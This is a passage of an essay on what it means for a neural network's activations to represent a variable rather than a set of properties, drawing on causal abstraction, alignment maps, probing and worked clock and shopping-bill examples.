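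One of Yetman's two main objections to Harding is that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and a representation in a model should likewise help explain the model's behaviour across many tasks. This is a good reason to look for a structure's use in more than one task, as researchers did when they found that the same neurons in Llama add ordinary numbers and months. But different downstream components can use the same activation in different ways, so any claim about *how* a network uses it has to specify which components.

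The other objection is to the misrepresentation condition. Harding, like Shea, requires that correct representation explain success and misrepresentation explain failure. Yetman replies that a driver who always reads an accurate map with the compass reversed will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is accurate only about the highways. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes its own conditions for beliefs, also omits the misrepresentation condition, calling it redundant for its purposes.

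Yetman's examples show that accuracy and success do not always coincide, but Harding only requires that error be possible. This requirement also helps distinguish variables from properties, because what counts as an error depends on the reader. When the clock's point for two o'clock moves forward slightly, reader A's answer shifts but reader B's does not. By the use criterion, the same activation misrepresents the hour for A and represents it correctly for B.

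### Matching a network to an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues make the idea of use more exact. They start from an algorithm that the network might be following and compare what happens when one intervenes on each of them. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if matching interventions have matching effects:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)}).$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the algorithm, and $i$ is an intervention on the network, such as a patch. The corresponding intervention on the algorithm is $\omega(i)$, and "Run" gives the resulting values. The *alignment map* $\tau$ translates activations into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation means that patching the network and translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

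One example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The answer is "yes" for two diamonds and two smiling faces, because the objects in each pair match. The answer is also "yes" for a diamond with a circle and a smile with a frown, because neither pair matches. It is "no" for two diamonds and a smile with a frown, because only the diamonds match.

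An obvious algorithm first sets a variable $B_1$ to "same" or "different" for the shapes, then does the same with $B_2$ for the faces, and finally checks whether $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. Now take a small network, simpler than the one Geiger and colleagues use. It codes each object as 0 or 1 and has four neurons:

$$n_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad n_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),$$
$$n_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad n_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

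Its output is $y=|n_1+n_2-n_3-n_4|$, and it answers "yes" when $y$ is 0.

No single neuron corresponds to $B_1$, but $n_1$ and $n_2$ together do. The alignment map maps them to "same" if they are equal and to "different" otherwise. It maps $n_3$ and $n_4$ to $B_2$ by the same rule. We code diamonds and smiles as 1, and circles and frowns as 0. The table shows what happens when the input is a diamond, a circle and two smiles, and we replace $n_1$ and $n_2$ with their values from other inputs.

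| Source of $n_1$ and $n_2$ | Neurons | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | Output $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1, 0, 0, 0 | different | same | 1 | no |
| Two diamonds | 0, 0, 0, 0 | same | same | 0 | yes |
| A circle and a diamond | 0, 1, 0, 0 | different | same | 1 | no |

When we set $B_1$ to the value shown in each row, the algorithm gives the same answer as the network. This also holds for the other inputs and patches of this kind, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

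Geiger and colleagues suggest that a part of a network takes its content from the variable it corresponds to. On this account, $n_1$ and $n_2$ represent whether the two shapes match. They also meet Harding's conditions, because they carry this information, the network uses it, and they can be wrong. In the second row, for example, they are in the state for "same" although the shapes differ, and the network gives the wrong answer.

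Trained networks rarely match an algorithm this neatly. In a network that had learned the same task, Geiger and others found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's variables, but found a match after rotating the activations. They therefore need some freedom in choosing the alignment map, but it has to be limited, because without any restriction almost every network would match almost every algorithm.

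### Use in general and the kind of use

This literature contains two separate claims about use. The first, which I'll call the *use requirement*, is that a state represents something only if later computation uses it. The second is the use criterion from the start of this article, that the kind of use determines whether a state represents a variable or a set of properties.

Dretske, Millikan and Harding all accept some version of the use requirement. Goldstein and Levinstein attribute a related condition to Jerry Fodor, that representations must have causal powers. Yetman makes a weaker claim, that his four conditions are jointly sufficient, and is neutral about whether they are necessary. Shea says his account covers many, but not all, explanations that rely on representations.

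The use requirement doesn't distinguish the clock's two readers. Both use the activation to get the right answer, and both would answer incorrectly if the activation were wrong. The activation therefore represents something in both networks.

Yetman contrasts representation with lookup tables. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, can't give the answer to 12 × 13. But he allows for tables that match new inputs to the nearest stored one. A translation system of this kind could match "kitty" to "kitten", the stored entry that shares the most pairs of letters with it, and return *chaton*. Yetman says that the system's stored categories are plausibly representations themselves. Reader B similarly matches a point to the nearest of twelve hours, so Yetman could count it as using representations too, even if it works as a lookup table.

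Causal abstraction alone doesn't distinguish the two readers either. The algorithm "add 3 to the hour" has a variable with twelve possible values. If we replace the activation for 2 with the activation for 6, both readers change their answer from 5 to 9, as the algorithm requires. Every other swap between whole hours also gives the result the algorithm requires. A table with twelve entries describes these results equally well, because it is the same function on these twelve values.

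To get from the use requirement to the use criterion, we have to say more about what the readers do. Let $v(h)$ be the value that the alignment map assigns to the activation $h$, and let $r(h)$ be the result that the readers compute from it. The activation encodes a variable for those readers if

$$r(h)=f(v(h))$$

for some operation $f$, such as adding, rotating or comparing, and two conditions hold:

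1. The same operation applies across the whole range of values, so that changing the value by a given amount has the effect that the operation requires, wherever the change starts.
2. The equation still holds for values, or combinations of values, that the network did not see in training.

An activation encodes a set of properties if the later computations that read it depend only on which category the activation falls into, and if one could change their response to one category without changing their response to the others.

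Without the condition about training, the equation would tell us very little, because one can write down a function for any table. The condition separates the two readers that learned the clock without seeing seven o'clock, because only the one that rotates the circle gets seven o'clock right. Geiger and colleagues endorse a similar restriction, which they trace to Shea. Under this restriction, when we want to predict how a system will behave on new inputs, we should attribute representations to it only if they help to explain how it generalises. For example, if a child can compare faces but fails when the faces are replaced by arrows, they conclude that the child's internal state represents sameness only within a limited domain.

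Philosophers who discuss use sometimes come close to the use criterion. Yetman quotes Rosa Cao's requirement that changing a representation should change behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". This leads to the use criterion once we specify what an intelligible change would be for each kind of content. If the content is the number 36, adding 1 to it should raise the sum by 1, whereas if the content is "ends in 6", replacing it with "ends in 7" need only retrieve the entry for 7.

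### What counts as new

Success on new inputs isn't enough to show that a network encodes a variable. Yetman describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small model on moves in the board game Othello, leaving out a quarter of the possible games. The model still made legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time when tested on games from the full range, which is evidence against it relying on a table of memorised games. But each square on the board has only three possible states, and a new position is a new combination of these familiar states, so a network could handle it by encoding only categories.

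Modular addition also combines familiar numbers in new pairs, but the network can work out an unseen sum only from the relations between the numbers. So for a variable, success on new inputs has to depend on how the values are related to one another.

Patel and Pavlick came closer to testing this with colours, as Yetman reports. They gave a language model sixty examples pairing colour codes with names, all from a limited part of the colour spectrum, and asked it to name colours from a different part. The correct name was among the model's top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they paired the codes and names at random. They then rotated the codes, which changed every pair but preserved the colours' distances and directions from one another. The score was 36 per cent, so the model probably wasn't just recalling pairs from its training data.

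This suggests that the model used the relations between colours, but it doesn't identify the activations or the operation involved. Yetman himself argues that behaviour can't settle such questions. A driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road or always turned right.

The equation doesn't have to hold perfectly or everywhere. GPT-J gets about a fifth of its two-digit sums wrong, and a list of all its 10,000 answers would describe its behaviour more accurately than "it adds the two numbers". Geiger and colleagues discuss the same problem in relation to misrepresentation. We can say that a network has made a mistake only if we prefer a simple algorithm that it follows imperfectly to a complicated one that includes all its errors. A claim that something is a variable should therefore specify how closely the readers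 follow the operation and over what range of values, since the claim may hold for numbers up to 99 and fail for larger ones.

### Available variables and represented variables

A definition can also combine geometry and use. On this view, the arrangement of the activations makes a variable available, but the network represents the variable only if later computation operates on it. The view resembles Baker and colleagues' distinction between usable and used information.

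Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, make a similar division for linear representations. They separate *representation formation*, the step from the input to the activation, from *representation use*, the step from the activation to the output. For formation, it must be possible to read the feature from the activation with a linear function, up to an error of $\varepsilon$:

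$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\ell\big(W h(x)+b,\ y(x)\big)\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for the input $x$, $y(x)$ is the feature's true value, $\ell$ measures the error, and the average is over a specified set of inputs $D$. To meet the condition for use, a state must meet the condition for formation, and a specified intervention on the activation must change the output in the corresponding way.

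A probe's accuracy depends heavily on how researchers define the feature. In another Othello model, probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When Nanda and others instead probed for whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was, accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

For the same reason, the definition by information can't distinguish a variable from properties. Researchers can let $y$ be one of seven weekday labels or a point on a circle, and a clean ring of weekdays will pass both tests. The definition by use has the same limit as the weekday patches, which would succeed whether the network used a table or a rotation. It would also need the two conditions on the operation.

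A contributor to *Mallory: Representation in LLMs*, a discussion on the Brains blog, makes a distinction the mixed view needs, between medium and format. The *medium* determines how many dimensions a state could vary in, and the *format* depends on which of these dimensions the operations are sensitive to. One can keep adding dimensions to the medium without adding any operation that uses them. In the clock example, the circle is the medium. Reader A is sensitive to the exact angle, and reader B only to the nearest hour.

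The mixed view classifies the cases like this:

| Case | Is a variable available? | What do later layers represent? |
|---|---|---|
| Clock with reader A | Yes | A variable |
| Clock with reader B | Yes | Twelve properties |
| Clock with the hours shuffled and reader B's stored points moved to match | No | Twelve properties |
| Sixth circle in the modulus-113 embeddings | Yes | Little or nothing |

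This answers the worry about retraining the last layers of a model. The early layers make the same variable available before and after the retraining, but the retraining changes whether the network represents it. The same account also explains why geometry is useful evidence, since a simple reader can perform an operation only if the geometry allows it. If the hours are shuffled around the circle, for example, a reader can't add three hours with a single rotation.

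A large MLP layer could still use a table to put the shuffled hours back in order and then rotate them. The hour would then become a variable partway through the layer, although it wasn't one for the table at the start. Whether a variable is available therefore depends on how much computation we allow before the operation begins. If we allow enough, the variable is available from any set of distinguishable points, and we can no longer infer anything about the shape from the variable's availability.

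The mixed view agrees with the use criterion about what a network represents, so defenders of the geometry criterion may think it concedes too much. They could reply that "available" is the more useful concept because it covers what a network could learn to do with a little more training. The two sides would then agree about every measurement on the clock and disagree only about which fact to call representation. That choice still affects what evidence is needed, because a plot of the circle can establish that the variable is available, but only an experiment on the circle's readers can establish that the network represents the variable in the mixed view's sense.

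## Where a definition by use runs into difficulty

Any experiment on a circle's readers requires assigning values to activations. For example, before researchers can check whether a reader adds three hours, they have to decide which activations count as 2, which as 2.4 and which as 3. In the definition of a variable by use, the alignment map $v$ makes this assignment, and so far nothing limits what the map may be.

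### A map that does the network's work

Reader B in the twelve-hour clock looks up the nearest whole hour, so it answers 5 for an activation at 2.4. If $v$ reads the hour from the angle, B fails the test, because 2.4 + 3 is 5.4. But $v$ could instead round to the nearest hour. The activation at 2.4 then counts as 2, B's answer is exactly 2 + 3, and the equation $r(h)=v(h)+3$ holds everywhere on the circle. This choice of $v$ puts the rounding in the map without changing the network.

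Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is very general. If researchers may use any reversible alignment map, then every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
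- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

These conditions are fairly mild. For example, the paper proves that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly meets the second one, if its numbers have unlimited precision.

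The clock example shows how the proof works. Take the network with reader B and an algorithm that first records whether the hour is even or odd, then compares this record with the hour itself. If they agree, it adds three; otherwise, it answers 12. In normal operation the record and the hour always agree, so the algorithm gets every hour right.

To find the record of "even" or "odd" in the network, we translate each activation into two new numbers, $p$ and $q$, both equal to the hour. Two o'clock becomes (2, 2) and five o'clock becomes (5, 5). We declare that $p$ holds the record. Patching the record from two o'clock into a run on five o'clock gives (2, 5), which no hour produces, so we can match this pair to any unused activation. The algorithm answers 12 here because the record is "even" and 5 is odd, so we match (2, 5) to a point very close to nine o'clock, where reader B also answers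 12. For (3, 5) the algorithm answers 8, so we choose a point very close to five o'clock.

There are 132 such pairs, and infinitely many points near each hour. Every patch now has the effect the algorithm requires, although reader B never checks whether anything is even. The map contains the whole comparison as a list of 132 entries.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that simple accounts of computation imply that almost any physical object runs almost any program. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and if we label the first as the program's first state, the next as its second and so on, the rock counts as running the program. David Chalmers replied that an object runs a program only if the program's parts correspond to parts of the object, and those parts have the right effects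 on one another. Geiger and colleagues point out that the new theorem is a stronger triviality argument, because its conclusion that every network implements every algorithm holds even when tests of cause and effect are included.

### Maps that work on untrained models

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps. They compared maps that leave the neurons as they are, linear maps that rotate or reflect the activations, and nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks. They scored each map by how often a patch made the network give the answer the algorithm required.

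In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it should name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The models tested were Pythia models with between 31 and 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. Nonlinear maps nevertheless scored about 100 per cent on untrained models of every size, with random weights. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

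The map must have supplied most of what the model lacked. The test sentences were new, but they reused names from the map's training data. When the researchers tested with different names, no map worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

Geiger and colleagues are somewhat reassured that such maps are hard to find, and say that even reversible networks could not learn them. In the main experiments, though, the networks failed to learn the maps for only one algorithm, which judged whether two pairs of objects show the same relation. That algorithm copied the first object and did everything else in one step.

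### Limiting the map, or testing it on new inputs

One reply is to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't round 2.4 to 2 or match 132 pairs to arbitrary points. In the mango task, the linear map's score also rose roughly in line with the model's ability during training.

But this reply brings geometry back into the definition, because whether a linear map can extract a variable depends on how the activations are arranged. The criterion is then no longer only about what readers do. Its defenders can still justify the restriction to linear maps by how readers use the activation. Attention heads and MLP neurons both start by taking weighted sums of it, so a linear map extracts roughly what a reader can extract in its first step.

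The restriction can also be too strict. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and others trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks store each symbol as a direction and its position as the length of the vector along that direction. No linear map separates the positions, yet the networks use them. Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

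*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests a way to tell whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. The method measures how well a linear map turns one model's activations into the other's, and compares the result with the same measure for variants of each model. Sun and Toneva tried it on six hand-written procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of the procedures sort the list, and two use counting to detect duplicates.

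The researchers built 100 networks for each procedure. All were at least 96 per cent accurate, so their answers would hardly have shown which procedure each one used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement was 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between the sorting and counting networks. In these purpose-built networks, at least, the arrangement of the activations was good evidence of the procedure.

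Another reply is to allow complicated maps but require them to work on new inputs. The test with new names supports this, since it separated the trained model from the untrained one. The task with pairs of objects is less encouraging. Its objects are random lists of four numbers, so nearly every test object is new. Yet in the best run, a nonlinear map scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network, with only two possible answers. The map itself had probably learned to compare the objects.

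Success on new inputs therefore can't show that the network, rather than the map, performs the computation. Researchers need to choose the type of map in advance and also fit a map of that type to an untrained copy of the network. If the map does as well on the untrained copy, they have learned very little about the trained network.

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm even if only a very strange map connects the two, because with the map we know exactly how to control the network. But they don't think this always explains much. Their view may be acceptable for "implements", but it helps little with "represents". If every network represented every variable in some sense, we would still need a narrower sense to distinguish the clock's two readers.

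### Twelve detectors that add up to a rotation

Even with a fixed map, a rotation can be hard to recognise. Suppose a layer contains twelve detectors, one for each hour. The detector for the angle $t_j$ responds to an input at angle $t$ with strength $\cos(t-t_j)$, and it writes a vector of that length at the angle $t_j+s$. This looks like a lookup table, because each detector has its own hour and its own answer. But the twelve vectors add up to

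$$\sum_{j=1}^{12}\cos(t-t_j)\begin{pmatrix}\cos(t_j+s)\\ \sin(t_j+s)\end{pmatrix}=6\begin{pmatrix}\cos(t+s)\\ \sin(t+s)\end{pmatrix},$$

which is the input rotated by $s$ and made six times longer.

To see why, multiply out the first coordinate of one term:

$$\cos(t-t_j)\cos(t_j+s)=\tfrac12\cos(t+s)+\tfrac12\cos(t-s-2t_j).$$

The first part is the same for all twelve detectors and adds up to $6\cos(t+s)$. In the second part, the angle goes round the circle twice in equal steps, so the cosines cancel. The second coordinate works the same way.

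We can check this for an input at 2.4 hours, or 72 degrees, with $s$ equal to 90 degrees. The table lists the six detectors with positive responses.

| Detector | Response | Writes towards | Horizontal part | Vertical part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.309 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 0.743 | 4 | −0.372 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.978 | 5 | −0.847 | 0.489 |
| 3 | 0.951 | 6 | −0.951 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 7 | −0.579 | −0.335 |
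| 5 | 0.208 | 8 | −0.104 | −0.180 |
| Total | | | −2.853 | 0.927 |

The other six detectors have negative responses and point the opposite way, so they contribute the same amount again. The full total is (−5.706, 1.854), which is six times (−0.951, 0.309). That point lies at 162 degrees, or 5.4 hours, which is the answer reader A would give. If the detectors were ReLU neurons, the six with negative responses would output zero, and the total would be three times the rotated point instead of six times.

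If instead only the strongest detector writes, the answers are the same as reader B's. At 2.4 the strongest detector is the one for 2, so the answer is 5. At 2.6 it is the one for 3, so the answer is 6. The detectors and the vectors they write are the same as before, and only the way they combine is different.

Finding detectors for single categories is therefore no evidence against a rotation. We have to distinguish a variable from a set of properties by the whole operation, from input to combined output. The same applies to the ten features on Haiku's curve of character counts and to neurons that respond to approximate cosets.

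There are also cases in between, with no natural point at which the variable turns into twelve properties. An attention head weights its inputs by exponentiating their scores, and the twelve detectors could be weighted in the same way. If we multiply their responses by 20 before exponentiating, an input at 2.4 gives 5.36, which is still close to the result of a rotation. Multiplying by 50 gives 5.20, and multiplying by 100 gives 5.06, which is almost the answer from the lookup table.

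Removing a detector does help to tell the extremes apart. Without the detector for 2, the direction of the sum of the other eleven is off by at most about 5 degrees, or a sixth of an hour, and at two o'clock it doesn't change. But if only the strongest detector writes, the detector for 1 or 3 writes at two o'clock instead, and the answer is off by an hour.

### One activation, two readers

If a single detector looks like a category but twelve together perform a rotation, we need to know which components to count as one reader. In a transformer, the residual stream adds up whatever the neurons in a layer write to it, and later layers receive only the sum, not each neuron's separate contribution. It therefore makes sense to group components whose outputs add up in the same directions before anything reads them, and to separate those that write different information for different purposes.

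Different later parts of a network may use the same activation differently. Published studies mostly follow one use of a structure at a time, so this example is invented. A language model keeps a running total of a shopping bill. One later part of the network adds the next item's price, 59 dollars, and another checks whether the total so far is over a limit of 50 dollars.

| Bill so far | Reader that adds | Reader that checks the limit |
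|---|---|---|
| 36 | 95 | within |
| 37 | 96 | within |
| 50 | 109 | within |
| 51 | 110 | over |

One later computation adds the bill, so each extra dollar raises its result by one, and for that computation the bill is a variable. The other uses only whether the bill is over 50, so for it the same activation encodes the property "over 50".

Even if we consider use by the whole network, not everything a language model encodes is a property, although its output is always a token from a fixed list. A list of outputs can follow one rule, as the 113 answers do in modular addition. GPT-J also answers sums with single tokens, and raising one of the numbers by 1 usually changes the answer to the token for the next number.

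How the whole network uses the bill also depends on the prompt. If the user asks for the new total, the answer changes with every dollar, but if the user asks only whether the bill is over the limit, the answer changes only when the bill crosses that limit. Harding's conditions allow for this by tying each claim about representation to a task, which suits researchers because they always have to test a network on some task. But the reader that adds might also be active during the yes-or-no question without affecting the answer. Someone who patched the bill and recorded only "yes" or "no" would miss that reader.

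Yetman, who wants claims about representation to cover many tasks, cites David Marr's remark that several algorithms can work with the same representation. He could say that the activation simply represents the bill, and that one algorithm needs its exact size while the other needs less detail. That description is reasonable for the invented model, but if we deleted the reader that adds, it would still imply that the network distinguishes 36 from 37, even though nothing in it would respond to the difference.

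The basic judgement is therefore about how a particular reader uses the bill, and the other judgements summarise these. We can say that a network represents the bill as a variable if at least one reader uses it that way. Requiring every reader to do so would be too strict, because a single neuron that checked the bill against the limit would disqualify it.

### Structures that nothing uses yet

GPT-2's activations for the days of the week form a circle, but the model does no better than guessing on calendar arithmetic. If no later computation uses position on the circle as an angle, the use criterion implies that the circle doesn't encode the day as a variable. But later computation might use it that way given a different prompt or after more training, and these two possibilities need different treatment.

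A clock network could contain both readers and normally use B, but switch to A when the prompt contains the word "exactly". Researchers who never try that word will find only twelve properties, even though the weights that rotate the circle are always present. It would be odd to say that the hour is a variable only when someone types "exactly". A claim about actual use should therefore cover what the existing readers would do over a stated range of prompts, including prompts nobody has tried.

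Yetman's definition already contains some of this, because by "robust" behaviour he means behaviour that would persist under small changes in conditions, even if those changes never occur. But he also requires a structure to have a causal role, which rules out structures that could acquire one but have not.

Further training is different because the reader doesn't exist yet. A linear probe is also a new reader trained on the network's activations. If a variable only had to be usable by some reader that training could produce, every successful probe would prove potential use. The use criterion would then become the same as decodability, the standard it was supposed to improve on.

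We can define potential use more specifically by asking what a particular kind of training would do. Geiger and colleagues note that to predict a network's behaviour after further training, we have to consider how it learns. Being able to read a structure doesn't guarantee that training will make the network rely on it. For instance, when Todd and colleagues trained Llama to form a more regular helix of character counts, its line breaks improved, but most of the benefit came from changes outside the helix.

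We can also ask how much computation must be added before a structure becomes usable. In the mango task, Sutter and colleagues tracked the 410-million-parameter model through its training. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly 100 per cent from the start, while maps with one or two layers reached this level later and a linear map came close only at the end. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. These scores come from tests with familiar names, so the early ones are weak evidence about the model. But simpler maps succeeded as training went on, which suggests that the information was becoming easier for a simple computation to use.

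A direct test on GPT-2 would keep the early layers fixed, train the later ones on half of the calendar sums and test them on the rest. A second run would repeat this with the seven weekday activations randomly swapped, so that Monday might have Thursday's place on the circle. A probe could still identify every day, because the seven points would be as easy to tell apart as before. If the later layers did better on the unseen sums with the original order, the circle would have a potential use in adding days that decodability alone doesn't capture.
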